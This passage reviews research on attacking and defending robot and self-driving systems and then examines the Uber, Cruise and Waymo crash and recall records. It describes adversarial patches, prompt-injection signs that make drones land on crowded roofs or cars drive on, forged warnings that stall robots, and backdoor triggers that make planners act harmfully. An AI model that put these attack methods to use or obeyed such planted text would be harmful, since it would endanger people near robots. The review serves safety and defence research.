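Ordinary clutter and lighting hurt pi0's performance as much as the adversarial ball did. RDT's performance fell somewhat more with the ball. If a factory robot's success rate halved, the operators could not tell from that number alone whether someone had planted an adversarial object or moved a lamp.

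The ball and the hard conditions together reduced pi0's success rate by more than their separate effects would predict. On the clear table, the ball left pi0 with 48 per cent of its successes, and the hard conditions alone left it with 47 per cent. If the effects were independent, the two together would leave about 23 per cent of its successes (0.48 × 0.47), for a success rate of 17 per cent. The actual rate was 1.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models depend more on visual detail in complicated scenes. It's also possible that a model already close to failure has no margin left for another disturbance. Under either explanation, attack tests on a tidy table probably underestimate the harm in a real kitchen.

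### Failing a task and endangering a person

In most of these figures, a task counts as failed whether the arm stood still, dropped the bottle or hit someone. Lu and colleagues saw their Franka arm release objects early, collide with its surroundings, grasp the wrong object and move erratically, but they do not report how often each happened. An attacker who wants a particular movement needs more control than one who only wants the robot to fail.

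Han and colleagues measured how often an attacker could make a robot perform a chosen action, such as freezing or moving forwards. Their attack produces a picture that should trigger the action whenever it is in view. An image generator keeps the picture looking natural, while an optimiser steers it towards the chosen action. In simulation, OpenVLA did what the attacker wanted in 82 per cent of steps when the attacker had full access to the model, and in 67 per cent when the attacker could only submit images and observe the resulting actions. Without the picture, the figure was 25 per cent, because the arm sometimes performs the chosen action anyway.

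These figures are more informative than the failure rates of 100 and 86 per cent in the same tests. In the black-box case, a third of the robot's steps were not what the attacker wanted. The attacker also needed about 200,000 queries to the model at the default setting, which a company could notice or limit. Han and colleagues also report results for patches they call "physical" because they designed them by attacking a model trained on real-world recordings, but they tested these patches in LIBERO too.

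They also tried the printed picture on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the picture came into view, resumed when someone removed it and froze again when it returned. In another demonstration, the arm moved forwards instead of freezing. Seeing the effect stop and return within one run is good evidence that the picture caused it, although a test with an ordinary picture would have been a useful comparison. The evidence covers only one task, and the paper does not give the number of trials.

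Freezing is often the safest thing an arm can do. To test whether an attack could endanger people, *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) based its measure of success on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. An attack succeeded if the arm brought a dangerous tool too close to a person, moved too fast or released an object at the wrong moment near someone, or touched something it should have avoided.

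The simulated trials tested the attack on two smaller models, ACT and Baku, in nine tasks. The attack broke the safety rules in 58 per cent of runs on average, but these violations were often only weakly related to task failure. When ACT had to place a cup on a plate, the attack reduced its task success to zero but broke a safety rule in only 20 per cent of runs. When Baku had to put an apple on a plate, the attack broke a rule in 70 per cent of runs but reduced task success by only a fifth. An operator who monitored only task completion could miss most of the danger in the second case.

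Huang, Wang and colleagues then tested a real UR3 arm that was holding a knife and had been instructed to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned towards a nearby person and approached them. This is the most alarming result from any of the robot arms, but it comes from a replay. The researchers digitally altered recorded images, used the model to calculate the arm's movements and then played them back on the arm. As in the replayed Apollo test, the model received no feedback from its actions. The attacker also had full access to the model and could alter every image. In a simulated test on ACT, the attack's success rate fell from 50 to 10 per cent when the attacker had to design the attack on a substitute model.

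The replay shows that the arm could physically carry out the dangerous movement. In normal operation, a separate safety system that monitors the arm's distance from people might stop the movement, but it would need sensors that the attacker had not compromised.

### Training on attacked images

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images so that it responds as it would to clean ones. Lu and colleagues applied their six camera attacks at random strengths to 30 per cent of the training data, then tested the retrained models in simulation against medium-strength attacks. These are the average success rates before and after retraining for two of the attacks.

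| Model | Ultrasound blur | Electromagnetic truncation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% → 44% | 4% → 16% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68% → 97% | 75% → 93% |
| pi0 | 89% → 93% | 84% → 91% |
| pi0-fast | 79% → 84% | 81% → 82% |

OpenVLA improved greatly under blur even though it still had only one camera, which shows that part of its earlier weakness came from training. It improved much less under the light projection attack, where its average success rose only from 42 to 45 per cent and its success on Long tasks fell slightly.

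Robustness usually reduces performance on clean images somewhat. Lu and colleagues put the average drop at about 3 per cent, but their own results give an average of 1.4 percentage points. OpenVLA lost close to 3 points, while pi0-fast improved slightly. On Long tasks, pi0 fell from 85.2 to 77.4 per cent, much more than the average drop, which would matter to anyone using it for work with many steps.

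These tests used the same types of attack as the training, so they show little about how the model would handle other types. More importantly, Lu and colleagues did not test the retrained models on the real arm. Pi0 had already done well against simulated truncation but then failed every real trial, so a rise from 84 to 91 per cent in the simulator is no reason to expect it to succeed on the arm.

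Xu and colleagues' defence retrains only the image encoder and leaves the rest of the VLA alone. If E is the retrained encoder, E₀ the original, v a clean image and v* the same image with a patch, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v*) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean images compatible with the rest of the model. The second makes a patched image produce nearly the same output as the clean one. Training keeps introducing new patches so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

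In simulation, retraining the encoder cut OpenVLA's average failure rate under Xu and colleagues' own patch from 100 to 66 per cent, and raised its failure rate on clean images by only about 1.5 percentage points. It also cut the failure rate under two older patch designs, which the encoder had not trained on, by 19 and 36 points. With random noise patches, the retrained model failed about as often as with no patch, so the method could help with ordinary clutter even where nobody expects an attack.

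The retraining does not protect nearly well enough against deliberate patches. The retrained model still failed 91 per cent of Long tasks under the attack it had been trained to resist, compared with 49 per cent on clean images. An attacker who obtained the new encoder could also design a patch against it. Simple filters are not enough either. When Wang, Han and colleagues blurred or compressed the images before OpenVLA processed them, their patch still made the model fail in about 80 per cent of runs.

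## Tests of language-model planners

The patches that misled robot arms were patterns with no meaning to a person. If a robot uses a language model as its planner, an attacker can also use ordinary words, printed on a sign or played through a loudspeaker. The model processes the operator's task, its standing instructions, camera images and perhaps a transcript of nearby speech together. Nothing reliably marks which words the robot should obey and which only describe the scene.

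Robots need to act on some of the words around them. A car should stop for a road worker's sign, for example, but an attacker's sign may look the same on camera. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone plants instructions in material that a model processes as part of its work.

This is also a fusion problem. An image of a mug with the word "phone" on it contains two kinds of evidence, the shape and the word, and the model has to weigh one against the other. CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text, converts an image and a phrase into lists of numbers, v and t, and measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

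similarity = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

CLIP learned to match images with text from 400 million captioned images, and words visible in an image can raise the score for an object that isn't there. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten labels cut accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Across models, the drop ranged from under 3 points to over 66.

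### Signs that redirect drones and cars

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead three systems. The first was a drone choosing between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. The second was DriveLM, which asks a model a series of questions about six camera views and then chooses a driving action. The third was CloudTrack, which searches drone images for a vehicle matching a description, in this case a police car.

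The attacker cannot see inside the model but can query it, and knows the robot's task and standing instructions. A second language model proposed short phrases and used the results on a set of images to propose better ones. A search then chose the phrase and the sign's colours together, by trying many combinations, keeping the best and trying more like them. It looked for the sign π that maximises

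Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, f gives the model's answer under its instructions p, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images on which the sign works. The attacker uses many images because they don't know exactly what the camera will record. Signs designed for a single landing image worked 84 per cent of the time on that image but only 48 per cent on new ones, while a sign shared across many images worked 73 per cent of the time on those images and 71 per cent on new ones.

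The success rate is the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted. The headline rates are 72.8 per cent for landing, 81.8 per cent for DriveLM and up to 95.5 per cent for CloudTrack, where the average was about 92 per cent. The table gives the results on images that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
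| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL2.5 without a sign and more with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading, which would mean that a more capable model can be easier to mislead, but two models are too few to establish that. InternVL2.5's landing result is also hard to interpret. A drone that picked one of the two roofs at random would choose the crowded one about half the time, so the sign may have confused the model more than it steered it to that roof.

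The wording mattered most, but colour had a surprisingly large effect. With the best phrases in plain colours, the landing attack on GPT-4o worked 25.5 per cent of the time, about a third of its success rate with optimised colours. In one DriveLM scene, the same word failed in one colour scheme and worked in another. A person who decided to obey the sign would hardly care about its colours, so the model's behaviour seems less systematic than following a written instruction.

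The team also tested the landing attack in a closed-loop flight simulator. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a debris-strewn roof in 92 per cent of runs when that roof carried a sign describing it as safe. The team doesn't report the number of runs.

For a physical test, they put a second robot in front of a small robotic car and printed the signs on paper. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to drive on for 4 per cent of the car's camera images. The rate rose to 88 per cent with a sign on the obstacle and 93 per cent with one beside it. InternVL2.5's rate was 17 per cent without a sign, 54 per cent with one on the obstacle and 42 per cent with one beside it. The researchers counted wrong commands on photographs and don't give a collision rate.

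GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the robot ahead and the risk of hitting it, then recommended driving on because of the sign. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but this one shows that the model had recognised the obstacle. Comparing detections from several sensors would therefore have found no error. An automatic brake that acts on measured distance probably would have stopped the car, because the sign's words don't change the distance to the obstacle.

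Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, so these percentages are a poor guide to a robot built today. A current model could be more vulnerable because it reads text better, or less vulnerable because it has better judgement. The underlying difficulty remains, because a robot that ignored all text would also ignore road workers' signs, and one that obeyed only authenticated instructions would be hard to use in a street full of strangers. Burbano and colleagues discuss filters and further training as defences but did not test them.

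### A false label that reaches the gripper

Iranmanesh and Liu tested whether a misread label would persist through mapping, navigation and grasping. They used HomeRobot, a simulated household robot that finds a requested object, picks it up and delivers it elsewhere in the home. They put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, where the robot would see it before the real object.

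Printed words don't fool HomeRobot's normal detector, so the researchers added CLIP and let it override the detector whenever CLIP's similarity score reached 0.28. They did this to represent other robots that rely on models like CLIP, such as EmbCLIP, a navigation system they had already fooled. The results apply to that kind of design and don't show that the original HomeRobot is vulnerable.

Unrelated objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the requested object between 0.28 and 0.30. A sticker with the right word scored about as high as the object, so no threshold could accept the object and reject the sticker. The robot then stored the false label in a 3D map and did not check it again, much as a driving system's tracker can keep a ghost object. In several runs the robot passed the sticker, explored for a few seconds and returned to pick it up.

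With the sticker, the robot picked the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs (67.8 per cent). The researchers selected those 59 from a set of 1,199, keeping only runs in which the robot, without a sticker, either succeeded or failed at the final placement. It had completed the whole task in 10 of the 1,199 and failed to find the object in 860. Excluding the other runs isolates the effect of the sticker, but the robot was far too unreliable for home use.

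In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. The simulator allows a grasp whenever the gripper is close enough and doesn't model contact, so a real gripper might fail to lift a piece of paper from a table. The other three cases are more worrying: the sticker was partly hidden behind another object, CLIP gave that object the sticker's label, and the robot picked up a knife each time.

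Iranmanesh and Liu propose three untested defences. The first, running the classifier again just before grasping, would help if the sticker were gone by then. In their successful attacks it was still in view, so the same classifier would probably make the same mistake. The second, requiring the label to hold from several angles, has a similar weakness if the text is readable from all of them. The third, treating any crop with prominent text as suspect, addresses the cause more directly, but it would also flag harmless objects such as cereal boxes and medicine bottles.

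### Warnings that stall a robot

An attacker can stop a robot without making it misidentify anything. PlanFuzz stalled conventional planners with boxes and parked bicycles, and a forged spoken order stopped one of the VLAs from working. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) used short, plausible safety warnings for the same purpose, such as a report that the motor was overheating.

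The researchers tested four models newer than those in *CHAI*. Each model received a generated picture of a home, a household task and a transcript of nearby speech, and chose one of 25 actions. They inserted the warnings directly into the transcript, so the tests cover the model's decision but not speech recognition or a moving robot. They counted outright stops and other disruptions, such as calling a person for help or repeatedly acknowledging the warning instead of working.

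For the five most effective warnings, the table compares standing instructions that treat audio as trustworthy with ones that treat all audio as unreliable.

| Model | Stopped, audio trusted | Stopped, audio distrusted | Any disruption, audio distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 10% | 98% |

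Instructions to distrust audio almost eliminated outright stops in two models, but Qwen3-VL mostly replaced them with acknowledgements that did nothing for the task. More seriously, all four models responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards under the same instructions. The VLAs that ignored a forged order to stop raised the same concern, since they might also ignore a real one.

Better wording is unlikely to solve this. If a real warning and a false one produce the same transcript, the model can't distinguish them, just as fusion software can't determine from conflicting camera and LiDAR readings alone which sensor is wrong. The robot needs further evidence, such as a motor temperature reading or a check on who spoke. The speaker check has to happen before the software reduces the speech to text.

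The image did supply such evidence in some cases. Across all models and instructions, a warning about a spill on the floor caused a stop in only 2.4 per cent of trials on average, and one about an approaching child in 2.0 per cent, presumably because the picture showed neither. The warning about an overheating motor, which a camera cannot confirm or rule out, caused a stop in 10.9 per cent. So a warning doesn't always outweigh the image, and fusion helps when the camera can check the claim.

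Combining different warnings weakened that protection. Qwen3-VL stopped in 70 per cent of trials after one warning, 46 per cent after the same warning twice and 90 per cent after two different ones. For InternVL3.5 the figures were 38, 36 and 66 per cent, while Gemini-3-Flash hardly changed. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That would be reasonable if the warnings came from separate sensors, but here one attacker supplied them all. A simpler explanation is that using two different phrases gives the attacker two chances to find one the model is sensitive to. The researchers argue against this because a hazard report plus a stop command worked better than two stop commands, but the difference was small, at 31.3 against 28.0 per cent.

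Safety training doesn't seem to be the main reason the model stops. The researchers tested a version of Qwen3-VL with much of that training removed, and it stopped about as often as the original (14.5 against 13.8 per cent). The stops apparently come from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

### Different answers without an attacker

A language-model planner can also change its plan when nobody is interfering. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found robots with such planners highly sensitive to small changes in their prompts or in what they perceive.

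When Steinberg and Gal injected no warning, Qwen3-VL chose an action that did nothing for the task in 9.8 to 59.8 per cent of trials, depending on its standing instructions. InternVL3.5 did so in fewer than 4 per cent whatever the instructions. The exact range for Qwen3-VL is uncertain, because another result in the paper implies a rate of 66.5 per cent under the instructions to distrust audio. The seven sets of instructions each described a different defence, so they differed in meaning as well as wording. A fairer test of rewording would keep the meaning fixed, for example by asking a robot to "clear the table" and then to "take everything off the table", and compare the plans.

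The effect of an added instruction was also hard to predict. Telling the models to check warnings against the camera image cut Gemini-3-Flash's stops under attack from 71 to 13 per cent but raised InternVL3.5's from 45 to 71 per cent. Wording tuned on one model could therefore make a robot perform worse with another.

Answers also vary when the input stays the same, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Burbano and colleagues ran DriveLM eleven times on each unaltered image and took the most common action as the correct one. In the separate trials without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's intended action 2 per cent of the time and InternVL2.5 did so 33 per cent of the time. These figures include ordinary errors as well as random variation.

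If errors are independent, a planner with a 2 per cent error rate has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of making at least one error in 50 decisions. Taking the majority of three answers would reduce the error rate for each decision to about 0.1 per cent. But voting would help an attacker whose sign works more than half the time. If each answer had an independent 82 per cent chance of being the attacker's, the majority would be wrong 91 per cent of the time. Voting reduces random errors but strengthens any consistent bias, whether it comes from a sign or from the model's training.

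### Hidden triggers

Other attacks reach the planner through its instructions or its training. Jailbreaks have led language-model-controlled robots to write harmful plans, and Li and colleagues say they can lead robots to take prohibited actions or break safety rules. A backdoor is harder to notice because the robot behaves normally until a trigger appears. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a 2026 survey, sorts backdoors by their source: poisoned examples in a prompt, a compromised component, or tampering during training.

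*MuTRAP* (2025), from Binghamton University, describes a backdoor in which trigger words in an instruction make a task planner produce a harmful plan. The team demonstrated it on a mobile robot in a mock kitchen. The robot was supposed to cut a plastic apple, but when the researchers added two letters to the instruction, it made the cutting motion on a model of a human hand (Patel, 2026, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*).

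The researchers had compromised the model themselves, and the same letters would have no special effect on an uncompromised model. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* presents one harmful and one normal run on the real robot, and the rest are simulated. The real runs show that a planted trigger can affect how a robot moves, but they are too few to show how reliably it does so.

The practical risk comes from the supply chain. Patel quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, as saying that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use one from a third party. A company could test a compromised model on thousands of ordinary tasks without using the trigger, and the model would pass every test.

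Filtering unusual words out of instructions would not catch every backdoor. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger is a sequence of the robot's own actions. If T is the trigger sequence and Hₜ the list of actions so far, the planner follows the rule

if T ⊆ Hₜ, take the malicious action; otherwise, plan normally

The actions in T have to occur in order, but other actions can come between them. The attacker chooses a sequence that is rare in normal use but could plausibly occur. This version puts the rule in the model's standing instructions, where an operator could find it by reading them. A backdoor from training is stored in the model's weights, so there is no text to inspect.

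### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Because a language-model planner produces readable steps, software can check them before the robot acts. PROTEA, also from the Binghamton group, uses a second language model for this check. A harmful plan can be hard to recognise because each step looks harmless. For example, the robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several other tasks, put the cup on a table and later serve coffee in it.

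PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from its description of the room. It then checks the steps one at a time. The judge model receives the next action, the earlier actions and the current state of the room, and classifies the action as malicious or not. If it accepts the action, another call to the model predicts how the action would change the room, so the state used for the next check records that the cup now contains bleach. The judge doesn't receive the operator's instruction, so a trigger word there can't affect it directly.

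Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviours into them, either as a block or scattered among ordinary steps. They compared step-by-step judging with a simpler method where the model reads the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge model | Whole plan: precision, recall | Step by step: precision, recall |
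|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2%, 94.0% | 80.7%, 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3%, 85.5% | 75.4%, 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9%, 95.5% | 68.9%, 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA's step-by-step method added false alarms without noticeably increasing the number of harmful plans found. The judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The method did help three other models that had missed many harmful plans when they read each plan whole. Phi-4, the weakest, had found only 50.7 per cent of the harmful plans that way.

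Precision depends on how common harmful plans are in the test. If half the plans were harmful, these figures would mean that Grok-3-mini wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless plans when it read them whole and 43 per cent when it read them step by step. A home robot might carry out a thousand harmless plans for every sabotaged one. At those rates, its owner would soon switch the checker off, because each real attack would come with about 70 false refusals if the checker read plans whole, or 430 if it read them step by step.

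The researchers wrote the harmful behaviours and inserted them into the test plans, so the results don't show how well PROTEA would detect plans from the compromised MuTRAP planner. Each judge assessed each plan only once, although its answer could change on a second run. PROTEA also relies on the robot's description of the room without checking it. If a sticker has made the robot record a knife as a cup, the judge receives a harmless-looking plan to fetch a cup.

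Other guardrails use explicit rules. Altaweel and colleagues describe RoboGuard, from Ravichandran and colleagues, as a system that applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and removes unsafe plans. For instance, a rule against blocking exits has to become a list of places in the building where the robot must not put things. Once the rules are exact, software can check a plan against them without relying on a language model to judge it. But someone has to write rules that cover the danger, and the robot still needs the locations of the exits. Altaweel and colleagues also cite a study of jailbreaks which found that existing defences often missed attacks or raised too many false alarms.

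A reachability check calculates where the robot and the people near it could be by the time the robot stops, regardless of how the plan is worded. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.35 seconds to stop and travels about 11 centimetres. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 56 centimetres in that time, so the arm must begin to stop when they are 67 centimetres apart.

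This guarantee applies whatever caused the movement, including a sign, a trigger word or a random error, as long as the speed limits hold and the sensors detect the person. The robot also stops for people who are only walking past, because the calculation assumes the worst case. The guarantee covers only physical contact. All the movements of the robot that serves coffee in the bleach cup would pass, because it never comes too close to anyone.

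## What crashes, recalls and interference records show

In nearly every failure described so far, researchers chose the scene, the attack and the measure of harm. Crash investigations and recall reports cover machines that failed on public roads, usually when nobody was attacking them. These records show how an error in one component can pass through the whole system and injure someone.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

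On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

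The car combined data from LiDAR, radar and cameras, and reported no sensor fault during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her from then on, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
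| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and not moving, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its path |

Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Calculating speed requires at least two positions, so the software treated the woman as a new object with no known movement. It treated objects classed as "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. None of these rules gives a path across the road. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, adds that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

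A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. A simple tracker that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions and ignored her object class would probably have predicted in time that she would enter the car's lane. Zhang and colleagues later caused a similar fault deliberately by switching a car's label in a recording, which made the tracker drop the car's history.

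The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 70 km/h and was about 22 metres away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision would exceed those limits, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. The same conflict between steadiness and reaction time arises when a planner chooses a path beside a cardboard box.

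The car travelled almost 19 metres during that second. The rules then allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision, which it could not. The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

The delay clearly contributed to this, but removing it alone would have changed little. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment the software still predicted that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane. Without the delay, the other rules would still have prevented hard braking at 1.2 seconds, and the operator would have received the alert a second earlier, at about the time she looked up anyway.

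The car also limited how quickly braking could build up. If it had braked as hard as its limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at roughly 56 km/h instead of 63. Uber later raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 38 km/h.

Volvo's own automatic braking might have intervened, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of redundancy. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency, left Volvo's automatic braking enabled, dropped the one-second delay and kept an object's history when its classification changed.

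Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that the car would have classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each correction contributed. Uber also said that removing the delay had not increased false hard braking, though at that stage it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

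Uber's earlier worry about false alarms was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end collisions. The records do not show how many of these happened because the test car had braked unnecessarily.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent prepared for Cruise.

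The car had been tracking the woman for more than 30 seconds. Almost five seconds before it hit her, its forecasts for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them. But the software did not consider collisions between other road users, so the car did not slow down. It lost track of her two seconds before impact and classified her only intermittently after that.

The car was travelling at about 30 km/h when she entered its lane 6.6 metres ahead. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command half a second later, after detecting something unidentified in the road ahead, and was still travelling at 30 km/h when it hit her.

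The software then had to classify the collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car's response depended on details such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Here the software classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over.

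Koopman traces the mistake partly to the car's bodywork, which hid much of the woman from the LiDARs at close range. The software relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when tracking was already failing. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also had its position wrong and did not register that it was already in the lane beside the kerb, so it tried to pull over when it could have stayed in that lane.

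The car stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. It was already pulling over when remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. By then one of its wheels was spinning because the woman's body was resisting the movement. The software detected the wheel slip as a fault in the car's motion and gradually stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. This check on wheel speed limited the harm after the cameras and LiDARs, which cost far more, had failed to prompt the right response.

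Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Cruise's update changed the collision detection software so that the car would have stayed still in the same situation. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a person should stay still until remote staff allow it to move. That seems right for this crash, but a car that always waits after a bump would be easier to immobilise on purpose.

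### Waymo's recalls

US manufacturers describe safety defects in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it usually carries out a recall by updating their software, often before filing the report. The table covers eight recalls from 2024 to 2026. The November 2026 vehicle counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

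| Report filed | Vehicles | What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Cars hit a pickup truck on tow | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | Car hit a utility pole | Perception, and a gap in the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains and gates | Perception or planning |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Prediction, which misled the planner |
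| May 2026 | 3,791 | Car slowed for flood water but drove on | Planning |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Perception, planning or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | At least partly perception |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Car moved off against an officer's signal | Memory of the signal |

The vehicle counts mostly reflect fleet growth, because they include every car with the affected software, whether or not it ever had the problem. The last column is an interpretation of Waymo's descriptions. In its six reports up to July 2026, the field for the defect's cause is empty or marked as not reported.

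The clearest prediction error involved a pickup being towed in Phoenix. The tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane, and a Waymo car hit it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collision to an incorrect forecast of the pickup's movement. Minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Cars running identical software are more likely than two human drivers to make the same mistake, so an attacker who found a scene that fooled one car could expect it to work on the rest of the fleet.

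Software can detect an object and still judge it wrongly. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system could give such a pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. A car needs some such estimate to avoid braking for a plastic bag. A hard edge marked on the map between the pole and the road could have prevented the crash, but the map had none there.

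Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions with chains and gates to either how the system detected the barrier or how it responded. The report covers 16 collisions, none with injuries. A chain is thin enough to return few LiDAR points, so a perception error is plausible in some cases, but the report doesn't give the number of collisions for each cause.

In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. The planner already had a rule to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how, after the change, a car waiting for a school bus could drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because the software determined that the car was in the bus's way. The rule depended on the predictions and had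 caused no such problem before they changed, so testing the new prediction software on its own could easily have missed the fault.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour, and had updated every car by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes a car in Austin that stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes of the later incidents, which may include faults other than the one Waymo corrected.

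The simplest planning error involved a flooded road. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 64 km/h limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. Better sensors would not have helped, because the car had already detected the danger. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

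Freeway construction zones have been the hardest of these problems to fix. On one day in May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. From 1 October to 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report. Waymo then restricted where the cars could drive, but three more entered a construction zone on 9 November.

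Nobody was hurt in those 11 cases. But California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

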